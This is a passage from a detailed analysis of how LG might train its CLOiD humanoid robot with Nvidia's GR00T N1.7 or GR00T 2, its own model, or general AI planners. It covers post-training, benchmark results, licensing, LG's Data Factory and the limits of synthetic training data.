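N1.7 also describes hand movements relative to the hand's current position. "Five centimeters forward" means the same thing for a tall robot, a short robot and a person, while "1.1 meters above the floor" might be shoulder height for one and head height for another. This lets the model learn from videos of human hands as well as from robots, although a five-fingered hand still has to grip a towel differently from a pair of metal jaws.

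CLOiD isn't among the robots Nvidia has prepared GR00T for, so it would start with new input and output layers that have to be trained on examples from CLOiD itself. Nvidia has published a walk-through of this kind of post-training, in which a simulated Unitree G1, a small two-legged humanoid, moves an apple from a shelf to a plate. LG would have to go through the same stages.

**Recording examples.** Nvidia's team steered the simulated robot with a virtual reality headset and recorded 400 demonstrations over several sessions. At half a minute each, the demonstrations would total three hours and twenty minutes, not counting resets and failed attempts. Nvidia warns developers to choose the whole-body controller first, because the controller's joint commands become the examples the model learns to copy. If LG changed its controller later, it might have to re-record or convert the examples.

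The model receives long rows of numbers with nothing to mark which one is for the left elbow, so developers write a file that labels each group of numbers and each camera. They also attach an instruction, such as "move the apple to the plate", to the training examples.

In post-training, Nvidia left the language part of the model unchanged and trained the image encoder, the connecting layers and the diffusion transformer. It used one processor for 20,000 steps, with 12 examples per step. A university laboratory could therefore post-train the model for one task, and computing power shouldn't limit LG at this stage.

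To test a model, developers first compare its predictions with recorded movements it should be able to reproduce. Then they let it control the robot, which is harder because a small error moves the hand to a position that isn't in the recordings, and the next prediction starts from there. Nvidia's walk-through shows a 100% success rate from a single attempt, but the company recommends 100 or even 1,000 attempts for a proper estimate.

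Nvidia has also done this with a real G1. Nvidia's *GR00T N1.7 ApplePnP V1* (2026) is a version of the model post-trained on 402 teleoperated demonstrations of the apple task. Nvidia tested it on the robot but gave no success rate in its description of the model.

A robot with two legs is more complicated to control. For the G1, N1.7 can output compact codes that Nvidia's SONIC controller turns into commands for the legs, arms and hands. Nvidia supports the complete process, from recording to operation, only for the G1 with SONIC, so LG would have to do more than retrain SONIC for CLOiD.

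### The N1 experiments of 2025

Bjorck and colleagues tested N1 on the GR-1, a humanoid from the Chinese company Fourier. The robot worked at a table on 13 tasks, such as moving food between containers, putting things into a drawer and closing it, packing machine parts, and handing a cylinder to a second robot. People recorded 15 minutes to 3 hours of examples for each task. The team then post-trained N1 on these examples and compared it with Diffusion Policy, an established method that learned from the same examples without N1's earlier training.

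| Average score | Diffusion Policy, all examples | N1, 10% of examples | N1, all examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving objects between containers | 36.0% | 35.0% | 82.0% |
| Drawer, cabinet and chest | 38.6% | 62.0% | 70.9% |
| Industrial parts | 61.0% | 31.0% | 70.0% |
| Two robots together | 62.5% | 50.0% | 82.5% |
| All 13 tasks | 46.4% | 42.6% | 76.8% |

N1 did almost as well with a tenth of the examples as Diffusion Policy did with all of them. This is good evidence that training on many robots and tasks saves recording time on a new robot or task. In simulation, with 100 examples per task, N1 scored 45.0% and Diffusion Policy scored 33.4%.

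The reduction in examples N1 needed was smallest for industrial parts, where manufacturers would want it most. With a tenth of the examples, N1 scored only about half as much on these parts as Diffusion Policy did with the full set. In the packing task, N1 put 8% of the parts into the bin within the 30-second limit with a tenth of the examples, and 56% with all of them. N1 also did worse with unfamiliar objects, scoring 72% when moving new objects between containers and 92% with objects from the post-training examples.

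These scores are less precise than their decimal places suggest. The team gave partial credit, so 76.8% is not the share of jobs the robot finished. It ran only ten trials of most tasks and five of the packing task. If a robot succeeds in seven of ten trials, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 90%. The small number of trials probably explains why N1 scored higher on the cabinet task with a tenth of the examples (87%) than with all of them (70%).

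Post-training can remove abilities a GR00T model already had, which matters when LG adapts one to CLOiD. Before post-training, a robot running N1 could pick up an apple with its left hand, pass it to its right hand and put it in a basket. The post-training examples used only the right hand, and afterward the robot could no longer do the task. If a company records only the motion its factory needs, the model may lose abilities that made it attractive.

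Bjorck and colleagues described N1 as a model mainly for short tabletop tasks. Their experiments did not cover walking or how often such a robot fails over an eight-hour shift.

### What changed in N1.7

NVIDIA (2026) announced in April that N1.7 has a new vision-language model, Cosmos-Reason2-2B. It has the same architecture as Qwen3-VL, from the Chinese company Alibaba. It accepts images of different sizes and shapes without squeezing them into a square.

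| | N1 | N1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 2.2 billion | 3 billion |
| Vision-language model | Eagle-2 | Cosmos-Reason2-2B |
| Layer that feeds the diffusion transformer | 12th | 16th |
| Commands in a chunk | 16 | 40 |
| Time to calculate a chunk | 64 ms | About 70 ms |

The last three figures for N1.7 come from Shao. The 70 milliseconds don't include preparing the images or sending commands to the robot, and Shao didn't measure that time on a Jetson Thor. At 30 commands a second, the rate of the apple recordings, a chunk of 40 commands lasts 1.3 seconds. The robot can therefore go longer without a new prediction, though it shouldn't if things around it are moving.

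The largest change was in the training data. Nvidia added more than 20,000 hours of first-person video of people working with their hands. This built on the earlier *GR00T N1.5*, in which the model also learned to predict a compressed description of what the camera would see later. Nvidia found that this helped the model learn from human videos.

### How well N1.7 works

Nvidia wrote in N1.7's code repository that the model delivers "comparable performance to N1.6", its predecessor, with better generalization and language following. In the walk-through, it instead listed "consistent improvements" over N1.6. The gains were 10% and 61% on two tests from DROID, a project that uses a real robot arm, and 5% and 2% on two tests in the SimplerEnv simulator. Nvidia didn't say whether these are percentage points.

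According to the repository, results can vary by 5 to 6% between training runs because of random changes to the images. Neither SimplerEnv gain is larger than that, so both may be due to chance. The DROID gains are probably real, and the larger one would matter a great deal if it carried over to other robots. But N1.7 probably won't transform a robot that already works with N1.6.

Outside researchers have since tested N1.7 on their own tasks. *Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates of 94 to 99% on LIBERO, while Shao got 75 to 88% on the same four groups of tasks. Since both started from N1.7, the gap must come mostly from how they post-trained and tested it. LG's results will depend just as much on its post-training.

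Tests on real two-legged robots are closer to what LG plans. *HUMANO* (2026) post-trained N1.7 on 40 simulated examples for each of four tasks, including pushing a chair and moving a basket, then tested it on a G1 with five-fingered hands. The model succeeded in 72.5% of simulated trials and 45% of real ones, the best result of three models. The researchers used no real examples, so LG could probably do better by recording some on CLOiD.

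Training on real examples does not guarantee reliable performance, however. In *HumanoidToolBench* (2026), which tests whether humanoids can choose and use tools, the researchers trained N1.7 on both simulated and real examples. The real robot succeeded in four to six out of ten trials on four versions of the easiest level. In simulation, the model's success rate with the standard set of tools fell from 73–88% at the easiest level to 9–31% at the hardest.

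*LocoManiLab* (2026) gave N1.7 and two other models 50 real examples each of opening a fridge, carrying a cup from a shelf to a desk and handling boxes on a conveyor. N1.7 came second to XR-1, both in simulation and on a real G1. In simulation, all three models had their lowest success rate on the conveyor task, the one most like factory work.

Longer jobs give the robot more chances to fail. *Zero-HLM* (2026) tested N1.7 on three simulated tasks in which a humanoid walks and carries things. In one task, N1.7 completed the first stage in all 100 trials but the whole task in only 66. On average, it completed the whole task in 69.7% of trials, the highest rate of four models, and this rate improved as the researchers added simulated examples.

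These results suggest that N1.7 is among the better open models for humanoids but far from reliable after light post-training. LG could do better because it can record thousands of examples of a single job in a fixed place. This is much easier on a washing machine line, where the same panel arrives in the same spot all day, than in a home.

### What "reasoning" means

Nvidia calls N1.7 a "reasoning" model. NVIDIA's *Isaac GR00T N1.7* describes "structured reasoning at both the task and subtask levels", which is meant to keep the robot on task during long jobs. For the towel, the subtasks might be opening the basket, gripping the towel, carrying it over and letting go. The vision-language model is supposed to determine each next step, so the developer shouldn't have to program the sequence.

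In the setup Shao describes, N1.7 doesn't write out its reasoning as some chatbots do. Its diffusion transformer, like N1's, runs without waiting for the model to generate text, so engineers have no written plan to check if the towel ends up on the floor.

The same setup gives the model only the robot's current joint positions, not earlier ones. If the model also receives only the current camera image, it has no record of what the robot has done. It can detect a towel in an open basket, but it couldn't count the towels the robot had dropped into a closed hamper. Developers would have to add a memory or have another program keep track.

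It is unclear how much the reasoning contributes to Nvidia's gains over N1.6, because the company also changed the training data. An experiment by Lee and colleagues suggests that N1.7 had room for improvement. They trained its diffusion transformer to recover each movement and its immediate purpose, such as moving an object to its destination. The success rate rose from 64.3% to 84.7% on one SimplerEnv test and from 62.0% to 68.7% on real tabletop tasks.

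N1.7 mostly ignored changes to its instructions in a test by Jiang and colleagues. They set up six real scenes, each with several objects within the robot's reach, then changed only the instruction, asking for a different object. N1.7 completed the task with the requested object in 3.3% of trials. In 90.8%, it completed the task with the object named in the original instruction.

The instruction did reach the model, since Jiang and colleagues could read the name of the requested object from its internal numbers even though the robot went for the wrong object. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) traced the instruction's influence on N1.7's movements mainly to the early layers where the diffusion transformer looks up the image and word tokens. Changing a direction in the instruction had some of the largest effects.

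Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the fact that many robot datasets pair each scene with only one task, so a model can learn to recognize the scene and ignore most of the instruction. Their LIBERO results fit this explanation. When they replaced the instruction with a random sentence, N1.7 still completed 59.6% of the long tasks, most of which it could guess from the scene. In another group, where all the tasks share one scene and can be told apart only by the instruction, success fell from 97.5% to 4.0%.

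LG could reduce the problem when it records its examples. In the same laundry room, with the same objects present, its operators could put the towel in the basket, then the sock, and then hang the towel on a hook, each time with the matching instruction. The model could then no longer infer the task from the scene alone and would have to use the words. This takes more recording time than repeating one task. A robot that only carries panels in a factory may not need this variety, but a home robot that takes requests from its owner would.

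## Choosing between GR00T N1.7, GR00T 2 and LG's own model

LG has said that its two-legged robot will use Isaac GR00T, but not which version. GR00T N1.7 was available with a commercial license well before LG's announcement in August. Nvidia introduced its successor, GR00T 2, at a robotics conference in Austin, Texas, on 9 November, eight weeks before the robot's debut. LG is also developing its own robot foundation model. General-purpose AI models, built mainly for reasoning and programming, have also begun to control robots.

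### How GR00T 2 learns from human video

The N models learn to move by comparing their predictions with recorded actions, which an ordinary video of someone folding a towel doesn't include. For N1.7, NVIDIA used videos made with hand tracking so that measured hand positions could replace robot commands, but few videos include these measurements.

GR00T 2 is a world action model, which predicts upcoming video frames and the robot's movements together. One diffusion transformer produces both, according to *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* (易, 2026), an article in the Chinese outlet Huxiu. If a robot is about to push a part into a slot, the model has to predict both how the arm will move and what will happen when the part touches the slot. GR00T N1.5 already predicted a compressed description of future images during training, but in GR00T 2 predicting future images is one of the model's two main tasks.

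A little probability helps explain why this makes ordinary video useful. Let o stand for the current images and the instruction, v for the future video and a for the robot's movements. Then:

P(v, a | o) = P(v | o) × P(a | v, o)

P(v | o) is the probability of a particular future, such as the corner of the towel rising and the rest hanging from it. It involves no robot commands, so a model can learn it from videos of people doing laundry. P(a | v, o) is the probability of particular joint commands, given that future. A model needs robot recordings to learn this, but they can be less varied, because moving a hand ten centimeters to the left takes much the same commands whether it holds a towel or a sock.

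Since one network produces both outputs, it can learn from both sources. A simplified version of the training loss would be:

loss = video error + m × movement error

Here m is 1 for robot recordings and 0 for videos without movement data. Training on either type updates the layers that the two outputs share, so what the model learns about cloth from videos of people can also help it move a robot.

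Video still doesn't show how much force a person uses. Someone tightening a bottle cap looks nearly the same at half the torque, so a robot trained on such videos may turn its hand correctly but leave the cap loose. Predicting images also takes more computation than predicting movements alone. Even a small picture has tens of thousands of pixels, while CLOiD's two arms need only 14 numbers per command.

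Le Fil Robotique's *NVIDIA GR00T 2 transfère des compétences humaines aux robots* (2026), an AI-written summary of an English-language article, gives the amounts of training data.

| Training data for GR00T 2 | Hours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| First-person video of people | 402,730 | 92.3% |
| Demonstrations with a handheld gripper | 10,184 | 2.3% |
| Teleoperated robots | 23,500 | 5.4% |

易 gives the same figures, rounded. GR00T 2 had about 19 times as much human video as N1.7.

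Nvidia also measured the effect of adding human video and found that the model's average progress on 72 tasks with real robots rose from 50% to 70%. Progress includes partial credit, so a robot that picks up a part but fails to insert it still gets some credit, even though it hasn't completed the task.

The result is good evidence that more human video helps, but it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from predicting video and movement together. N1.7's approach also improved with more human video. NVIDIA reported that going from 1,000 to 20,000 hours more than doubled average task completion. Someone would have to train both types of model on the same data to separate the two effects.

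### Nvidia's tests on new tasks and new bodies

In another experiment, Nvidia gave GR00T 2 50 tasks that nobody had demonstrated on the robot in question.

| Demonstrations per task | Average success |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| One | 71% |
| Five | 95% |

*Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026), Nvidia's own account, gives the figures for one and five demonstrations. The 40% figure for the test without demonstrations comes from press reports. For that test, Docca wrote instead that the model completed 40 of the 50 tasks at least once.

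The two figures measure different things but are compatible. The robot completed 40 of the 50 tasks at least once and never completed the other ten. If it tried every task equally often, its 40% average across all 50 tasks works out to 50% across those 40. So without examples, it failed half the time even on tasks it could do.

The improvement after five demonstrations is striking because it took less than three minutes of robot data per task and about half an hour of extra training on a single RTX 5090, a graphics card for gaming PCs. Several outside tests of N1.7 used 40 or 50 examples per task and got much lower success rates, although their tasks were different and often included walking.

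A 95% success rate would still be too low for most production lines. A robot that moved 400 panels in a shift would fail with 20 of them, and someone would have to stay nearby to deal with them. Le Fil Robotique pointed out that the tests covered toys, popcorn and laboratory work under controlled conditions, and that there was no evidence on reliability over thousands of cycles.

LG couldn't expect these results from CLOiD straight away either. 易 noted that the model needs general movement data from a robot before it can adapt to that robot's hardware. Unless Nvidia already has such data from CLOiD, LG would first have to record CLOiD reaching, gripping and turning.

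After that, GR00T 2 could save LG some teleoperation through Nvidia's X-Adapt method, in which a robot learns a task from demonstrations by a different body. A robot with a five-fingered hand learned to line a laboratory funnel with filter paper and wet the paper, using only demonstrations by people, and succeeded in 65% of trials. A YAM, a robot arm with a simple gripper, learned to assemble a toy truck from demonstrations that people made with a handheld gripper, and succeeded in 60% of trials.

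The funnel result is more relevant to LG because CLOiD also has five-fingered hands. Employees could film themselves folding towels instead of steering a robot through every fold. But the success rate was 65%, so LG would still need robot recordings to finish training CLOiD.

Nvidia also tried marking where the robot should grip an object and let it go. On short tasks with the YAM arm, the markers raised success from 40% to 92%. This suggests that many failures came from choosing the wrong place or object rather than from clumsy movement. Markers might therefore help N1.7, which Jiang and colleagues found usually went for the same object after they changed the instruction. But a person or another program has to place the markers.

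For humanoids, Nvidia made a smaller version called GR00T 2 Turbo. It runs on a Jetson Thor inside a Unitree G1 and takes about 124 milliseconds per prediction, or about eight a second. Like N1.7, it is too slow to keep a robot balanced, so a faster whole-body controller carries out the movements.

The G1 served popcorn successfully in all 48 trials and cleared a table in 93% of trials. With only 48 popcorn trials, the true failure rate for that task could be as high as 6%. Still, these are the closest of Nvidia's tests to what LG plans, because they used a two-legged robot with the computer LG has chosen.

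Outside researchers have tested N1.7, but the published success rates for GR00T 2 come from Nvidia. GR00T 2 has also been ranked against other developers' models on shared benchmarks. In November, it was among the top three on four of them. *NVIDIA Open Models Invite Researchers to Break Ground Across Fields* (Liu, 2026) reports that by 7 December it was first on RoboCasa365 for household tasks, RoboDojo for dexterity and G1 Factory for factory work. The top-ranked model on a hard benchmark may still fail often.

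### Licenses and the December release

LG wants to sell robots, so it needs a model it can use commercially. Nvidia offers N1.7 under Apache 2.0, an open-source license that allows LG to change the model and sell products containing it without paying Nvidia or publishing the changes. LG must pass on the license and copyright notices, and it gets no warranty. As long as LG keeps to the terms, Nvidia can't revoke the license for the copy LG already has.

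Nvidia has not always made GR00T this easy to use in products. In 2025 it published the code under Apache 2.0 but put the weights, the trained values of the network's parameters, under its own separate license. A developer who wanted to use GR00T in industrial robots asked in a forum post, *Clarification on GR00T License for Commercial Use*, whether the license allowed this. When N1.7 came out, Nvidia said in its *EARLY ACCESS* announcement that the new license "removes the licensing barrier for moving to deployment".

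Nvidia has already published 100,000 hours of the human video for GR00T 2. It planned a December release of the weights, the code and instructions for adapting the model. As of 18 November it had not named a license, according to *Nvidia abre el software de GR00T 2 para robots en diciembre* (Maldonado, 2026).

Nvidia announced GR00T 2 among new open models on 1 December, but it had probably not released the weights by 7 December. Liu's post that day linked to a download page for a new navigation model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, but for GR00T 2 it linked only to Nvidia's research page.

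Nvidia might release GR00T 2 under the general license for open models that it published in April (NVIDIA, 2026). That license permits commercial use and lets companies distribute modified versions, and Nvidia claims no ownership of what the models produce. LG could probably build a product on those terms. If Nvidia chose a research-only license instead, LG could experiment with GR00T 2 but would have to negotiate before selling anything that contained it.

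### What the January date implies

LG will show the robot on 5 January. If Nvidia releases the GR00T 2 weights in mid-December, LG will have about three weeks to work with them, whereas N1.7 has been available since April.

The half hour of training in Nvidia's experiment is only a small part of the work. LG would also have to record CLOiD's movements, connect the model to the walking controller, run both on the Jetson Thor, and find out what makes the robot drop things or fall over. The legs are also new, and few engineers would change the model and the body in the same month before a public demonstration. If the robot uses GR00T on stage in January, the version will most likely be N1.7.

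LG could have received GR00T 2 early. By 9 November, Foxconn was already applying it to server manufacturing, Siemens was evaluating it for industrial use, and Nexuni was testing it for handling laundry. Docca didn't list LG among these companies, but LG and Nvidia have a joint task force, which would be an obvious way to share an unreleased model. The robot could also appear without any GR00T model in control, since walking onto a stage and waving requires only a walking policy and some prepared arm movements.

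LG need not keep the model it chooses for January for long. It can use the examples it records on CLOiD, which consist of camera images, joint positions, commands and instructions, to train N1.7, GR00T 2 or its own model. Changing the model takes more effort than reusing this data. NVIDIA described the step from N1.6 to N1.7 as a "drop-in swap", in which developers keep their settings and change one file path. But GR00T 2 has a different design, so LG should expect to redo more of the software around it.

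A sensible plan would be to show the robot with N1.7, record as much data as possible, and compare N1.7 with GR00T 2 on CLOiD once the license for GR00T 2 is clear. For the factory trials, a small gain in reliability would matter more than having the newest model.

### LG's own model

When LG said in August that it would keep developing its own robot foundation model alongside GR00T, it didn't give the model's size or design, any test results, or a date for putting it into a robot.

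LG could develop its own model while using GR00T. CLOiD would run on GR00T first, and LG would record what the robot did, including its failures and the corrections people made. LG would then train its own model on those recordings, test both models on the same tasks, and switch when its own did better.

To match just the teleoperated part of GR00T 2's training data, LG would need about 12 robots recording eight hours a day for a working year. A company of LG's size could do this, but Nvidia also used more than 400,000 hours of human video and will probably have released another version by the time LG catches up.

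LG might build its own model from an existing one. Apache 2.0 would let it train N1.7 heavily on CLOiD's data and sell the result under its own name, which would be much cheaper than training a new model. LG has not said which approach it is taking, so "own model" could mean anything from a new design to a GR00T model with LG's post-training.

A separate model would make the most sense where LG's needs differ from those of other robot makers. Nvidia has to support many robots, with hands ranging from two-jaw grippers to five fingers, while LG could design a model around CLOiD's hands and future touch sensors. The model could also use data from LG's appliances. For example, a washing machine can signal over the home network that its cycle has finished, so the robot wouldn't have to infer this from a camera image.

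### Whether LG becomes too dependent on Nvidia

When LG made its announcement, The Next Web argued that the deal didn't make LG special to Nvidia, which was "selling the same stack to every contender". Nvidia's actions since then support this. In October it added a reference humanoid, datasets and simulation tools to its Isaac platform. *NVIDIA expands Isaac robotics platform with new humanoid reference design* (Rojas, 2026) described the aim as drawing more industrial robot makers into one set of software.

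Nvidia also plans to invest in RLWRLD, a Korean developer of robot models, according to The Robot Report's *NVIDIA launches GR00T 2 and Isaac Lab 3.0 at CoRL* (2026). Nexuni is testing GR00T 2 on laundry, a chore CLOiD demonstrated at CES.

In a way, LG had already responded in its August announcement, which emphasized parts from its own companies, data from its own factories and its own model.

Jiang and colleagues got different results with N1.7 than Shao did, which suggests that what a company does with the model after downloading it makes a large difference. That gives some independent support to the case for LG's data.

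But GR00T 2 may reduce the value of LG's data. If five demonstrations are enough to reach 95% success, a competitor can record them in a morning. LG's advantage would then come from data on the remaining 5%, such as panels that stick together or towels with a sleeve caught inside. These cases are rare, so a company has to run robots for a long time to collect many of them. LG has the factories to do this, if it puts enough robots to work in them.

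Using its own model would make LG only somewhat less dependent on Nvidia. The model would replace GR00T, which LG can use for free, but LG would still buy Jetson Thor computers for the robots and Nvidia processors for the data centers. Nvidia lists only its own processors as supported for N1.7. Moving to another company's chips would mean adapting and retesting the software, and that cost would grow with every robot sold.

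LG was in a similar position with smartphones. Its phones ran Google's Android, like most of its competitors' phones, and it left the business in 2021 after years of losses. Samsung also used Android but remained profitable, helped by making its own screens and memory chips. A manufacturer can therefore stay profitable using shared software, but LG's parts would have to be good enough for customers to notice the difference. So far there is little evidence that its actuators are that good, and somewhat more that its cameras are.

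### General models that control robots

Jim Fan, who leads robotics research at Nvidia, opened his presentation of GR00T 2 by joking that winter was coming for robotics researchers. He was referring to general models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which can interpret a camera image, reason about it and generate instructions for moving a robot, despite not being designed for robots.

General-purpose AI models already score high on simulated robot tasks. In a study Nvidia published in October, GPT-6 Astra, working through additional control software, completed 74.8% of tasks on the simulated benchmark RoboLab-120, more than several specialized robot models. On the day Nvidia introduced GR00T 2, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and reported that it scored 64.9% on the 42 simulated two-arm tasks in RoboDojo.

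| General model | RoboDojo score |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 27.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 64.9% |

易 noted that these figures come from Anthropic's internal tests. Anthropic also showed Fable 5.2 using real robots to handle a Rubik's cube, twist a bottle cap and paint, but gave no systematic success rates for these tasks. GR00T 2 ranks first on the RoboDojo leaderboard, but Anthropic's result may not be listed there, so the ranking doesn't show which of the two models is better.

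The improvement from Fable 5.1 to 5.2 matters more to LG than the exact ranking. If general models keep improving at this rate, they could become better than specialized models at choosing what to do, and a company that had spent years developing its own model might regret not waiting.

Speed is the main obstacle at present. GPT-6 Astra took an average of 18.56 seconds to decide each of the robot's next actions, about 150 times as long as GR00T 2 Turbo. A job with 20 decisions would require more than six minutes of waiting. If the towel slipped, it could hit the floor long before the model responded. Models of this size also run in data centers, so the robot would need a constant network connection, and LG would depend on another supplier.

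A general model is better suited to planning, where a delay of a few seconds does little harm. Nvidia tested this by having a reasoning model plan the task and check the results while GR00T 2 carried out the movements. The robot tried to assemble three types of toy, 100 times each. GR00T 2 alone succeeded 71 to 84 times, depending on the toy, and the combination succeeded 97 or 98 times. The reasoning model could detect when a part fell or someone interrupted the work, and choose a way to recover.

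However, adding a planner doesn't always help. In *Atomic Policy* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a general model interprets the instruction and checks each step, a planning program orders the steps, and learned policies control the movement. In simulation, a robot arm had to open a drawer, put in a cube of the right color and close it. The best version of the system succeeded in 64.0% of trials, compared with 40.0% for the best model working from the whole instruction. But that version also used different movement policies, so the planner may not account for all of the improvement.

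In Zhang and colleagues' tests, adding the planner to the same action model, π0.5, raised its success at pushing blocks from 1.0% to 26.0% but lowered it on the drawer task from 40.0% to 16.3%. They suggest π0.5 had difficulty following the short instructions for each step. N1.7 could have the same trouble, since it often ignored a changed instruction in Jiang and colleagues' test. GR00T 2 looks more promising here because a planner can also show it where to grip and let go.

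LG could add a planner to either GR00T model, or later to its own. LG AI Research develops the EXAONE language models, and LG might prefer to use one of those for planning instead of paying OpenAI or Anthropic. LG would have to show that EXAONE is good enough at judging from an image whether a towel is folded.

### The options compared

| Option | License | Data LG would need | Time per prediction | Evidence |
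|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 | Apache 2.0, including commercial use | Dozens to hundreds of demonstrations per task | About 70 ms, not measured on Jetson Thor | Several independent tests, from 45% on a real G1 to 99% on simulated arm tasks |
| GR00T 2 | Not named by 18 November | General movements of CLOiD, then perhaps five demonstrations per task | 124 ms for Turbo on Jetson Thor | Nvidia's tests, with 95% on 50 new tasks after five demonstrations each |
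| LG's own model | LG's own, unless it builds on another model | Probably thousands of hours, or less if it starts from GR00T | Unknown | No known results |
| General model alone | Paid access on the supplier's terms | Possibly none | 18.56 seconds for GPT-6 Astra | High scores in simulation, few figures from real robots |
| General model planning for GR00T 2 | Both suppliers' terms | As for GR00T 2 | Probably seconds for plans, 124 ms for movements with Turbo | Nvidia's toy assembly test, with 97 or 98 successes in 100 attempts |

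## Collecting and generating the training data

Whichever model LG chooses, it has to produce most of CLOiD's training examples itself.

### Why robots have so few examples

Developers of language models began with a huge supply of text that people had written for other reasons. *EgoDex* (Hoque, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that there is no internet-scale collection of data on skilled handwork. A recipe may include the instruction to knead the dough, but not how hard to press or where to put each finger.

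Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, puts the gap at about 100,000 years. In *How to Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, he converts the words and images used to train large models into time. The result is easy to check for text. Suppose a model learns from 11 trillion words and a person reads 240 words a minute:

11 trillion ÷ 240 ≈ 46 billion minutes ≈ 87,000 years

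LG's target of 100,000 hours equals 11.4 years of continuous recording. The comparison is rough, because an hour of robot data includes several camera views and dozens of joint readings, but much of it is repetitive. Even GR00T 2's training set, which is mostly video of people, totals only about 50 years.

Goldberg favors collecting data from robots that already do paid work. He says Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, has gathered 200,000 hours of data from its parcel-sorting robots. That is twice LG's target, and all of it is real data, though it covers a narrow range of movements. LG doesn't yet have a large fleet of humanoids at work, so it has built a facility to train them.

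### The Data Factory in Yangjae

The Data Factory has a basement and three floors above ground, with a total floor area of 10,000 square meters. LG Electronics described its main spaces in August.

| Space | What happens there |
|---|---|
| Copy of a home | CLOiD repeats cleaning tasks |
| Copy of the Tennessee washing machine line | CLOiD moves, stacks and assembles parts |
| Logistics area | Robots work with LG CNS's warehouse automation |
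| Hand-training space | LG Innotek trains robotic hands |
| Checking areas | Staff validate and refine the recordings |

The Investor gave the area as 33,000 square meters. That is almost exactly 10,000 pyeong, a traditional Korean unit of floor area, so someone may have confused the units. The outlet also reported that LG planned to start with 100 CLOiD robots in July and, according to industry sources, wanted 300 by the end of the year. LG's own year-end figure is "several hundred".

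The factory is open, but LG has not confirmed that it is fully running. It was still under construction in August. In October, LG Electronics' chief financial officer, Kim Chang-tae, said full operation would begin in the fourth quarter, and in early November the factory was partly running (황, 2026, *LG전자, '로봇 두뇌' 키우는 데이터팩토리 본격 가동⋯내년 50만시간 확보*). LG and South Korea's industry ministry held an opening ceremony on 3 December (안, 2026, *"로봇 상용화 지원사격"…LG전자 6만시간 개방·정부 전주기 전략 시동*).

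At the event, LG agreed to open the site to startups and universities. Together they aim to produce 60,000 hours of movement data by 2030 and release it for free. The data will cover 30 standard processes in nine industries, according to 吳 (2026), in *韓國攜手 LG 電子建資料工廠 拚 2030 年產出 6 萬小時機器人動作數據*. The government wants to set quality standards for such data by March 2027 and, starting that year, to add ten more data factories, each for a particular industry.

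The quality standards may turn out to be the most useful part. Without them, an hour of data might be a clean recording of 180 panel transfers at one company and include long pauses while the operator adjusts a headset at another.

### From a recording to a trained robot

LG has named its tools but has not published a detailed procedure. Work with Nvidia's software would usually go through the following stages, using a washing machine panel as an example.

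An operator records training data by teleoperating CLOiD. At 30 readings a second, a 20-second panel transfer produces 600 sets of images, joint positions and commands. The operator then moves the panel, changes the lighting and repeats the transfer, because a model trained with the panel in only one place may reach for that place even when the panel isn't there.

**Checking and labeling.** Staff remove recordings with missing images or faulty sensors, then label the rest with the instruction and whether the robot succeeded. They also have to check that the camera and joint sensors are synchronized. If the camera lags by a tenth of a second while the hand moves at 25 cm a second, the image shows the hand 2.5 cm from its recorded position, and the model may learn to close the fingers at the wrong moment. Failed attempts are worth keeping for analysis, but a model trained to copy them will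 learn the same mistakes, such as dropping panels.

**Variation in simulation.** Isaac Sim calculates how virtual objects move and what the robot's cameras would see. Isaac Lab runs many such simulations at once to train and test policies. To turn one recording into many, software can move the virtual panel and shift the part of the hand's path near it by the same amount:

new hand position = recorded hand position + (new panel position − recorded panel position)

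If the panel moves 15 cm to the right, the grip does too, and if the panel also turns, the software rotates the path. The simulator runs the new movement and keeps it only if the virtual robot succeeds. With 50 positions for each of 100 recordings, LG could get up to 5,000 examples, but they would all use the grips from the original 100 recordings.

**New scenes from Cosmos.** Nvidia's Cosmos models generate video, so the training data can include objects and surroundings that nobody has built in a simulator. Nvidia's *R²D²* describes a method called DreamGen, in which developers first train a Cosmos model further on a small set of recordings from their robot. They then give it a starting picture and an instruction, such as "lift the panel from the cart", and it generates a video of the robot doing so.

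The video contains no joint commands, so a second network, an inverse dynamics model, estimates them by comparing successive frames and inferring which movement would have led from one to the next. Nvidia used synthetic data of this kind to develop GR00T N1.5 in 36 hours, and estimated that collecting the data by hand would have taken nearly three months.

Engineers train the model on the recorded and synthetic examples, then test it on panels and positions left out of the training data. If, for example, CLOiD handles single panels well but fails when two stick together, the engineers record people using the robot to separate them, create variations of those recordings and train the model again. They also have to repeat the earlier tests, in case the model has lost other abilities.

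LG CNS built PhysicalWorks to connect these stages. According to LG CNS's *RX(Robot Transformation)*, the platform has two parts, Forge and Baton. Forge gathers data from teleoperation, human video, simulation and video-generating models. It filters the data automatically and handles training and verification. Baton assigns work to robots from different manufacturers and monitors them. If the two panels stick together on a real production line, Baton can send the record of the failure back to Forge.

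This could save engineers a lot of time moving files between programs. LG CNS claims that Forge "significantly shortens" robot training, but its product page gives no measurements. Automatic filtering can also discard the unusual cases a robot most needs to learn. The company says that robots which perform well in a laboratory often disappoint at industrial sites.

### How synthetic data can mislead a robot

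NVIDIA argues that synthetic data is most useful for situations that are rare or dangerous to record. For example, it would be unsafe to repeatedly film a child running in front of a robot. Synthetic data also works well for varying conditions that a simulator can reproduce accurately, such as the position of a box or the direction of the light.

Contact is harder. Suppose CLOiD lifts a 3 kg panel by pressing a hand against each side. Friction at the two hands has to support the panel's weight of 29.4 newtons, so each hand must press with a force of at least:

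29.4 ÷ (2 × friction coefficient)

| | Friction coefficient | Force needed from each hand |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated panel | 0.6 | 24.5 newtons |
| Real panel with a film of oil | 0.3 | 49 newtons |

A policy that learned to press with 30 newtons would lift every panel in simulation but drop every oily one in the factory. More simulated lifts with the same friction would only reinforce the error. Developers can vary the simulated friction, as they do with the floor when training a robot to walk. But to grip safely down to a coefficient of 0.2, each hand would have to press with 73.5 newtons, which might dent a thin panel. Measuring friction on real panels is therefore more useful than adding simulated ones.

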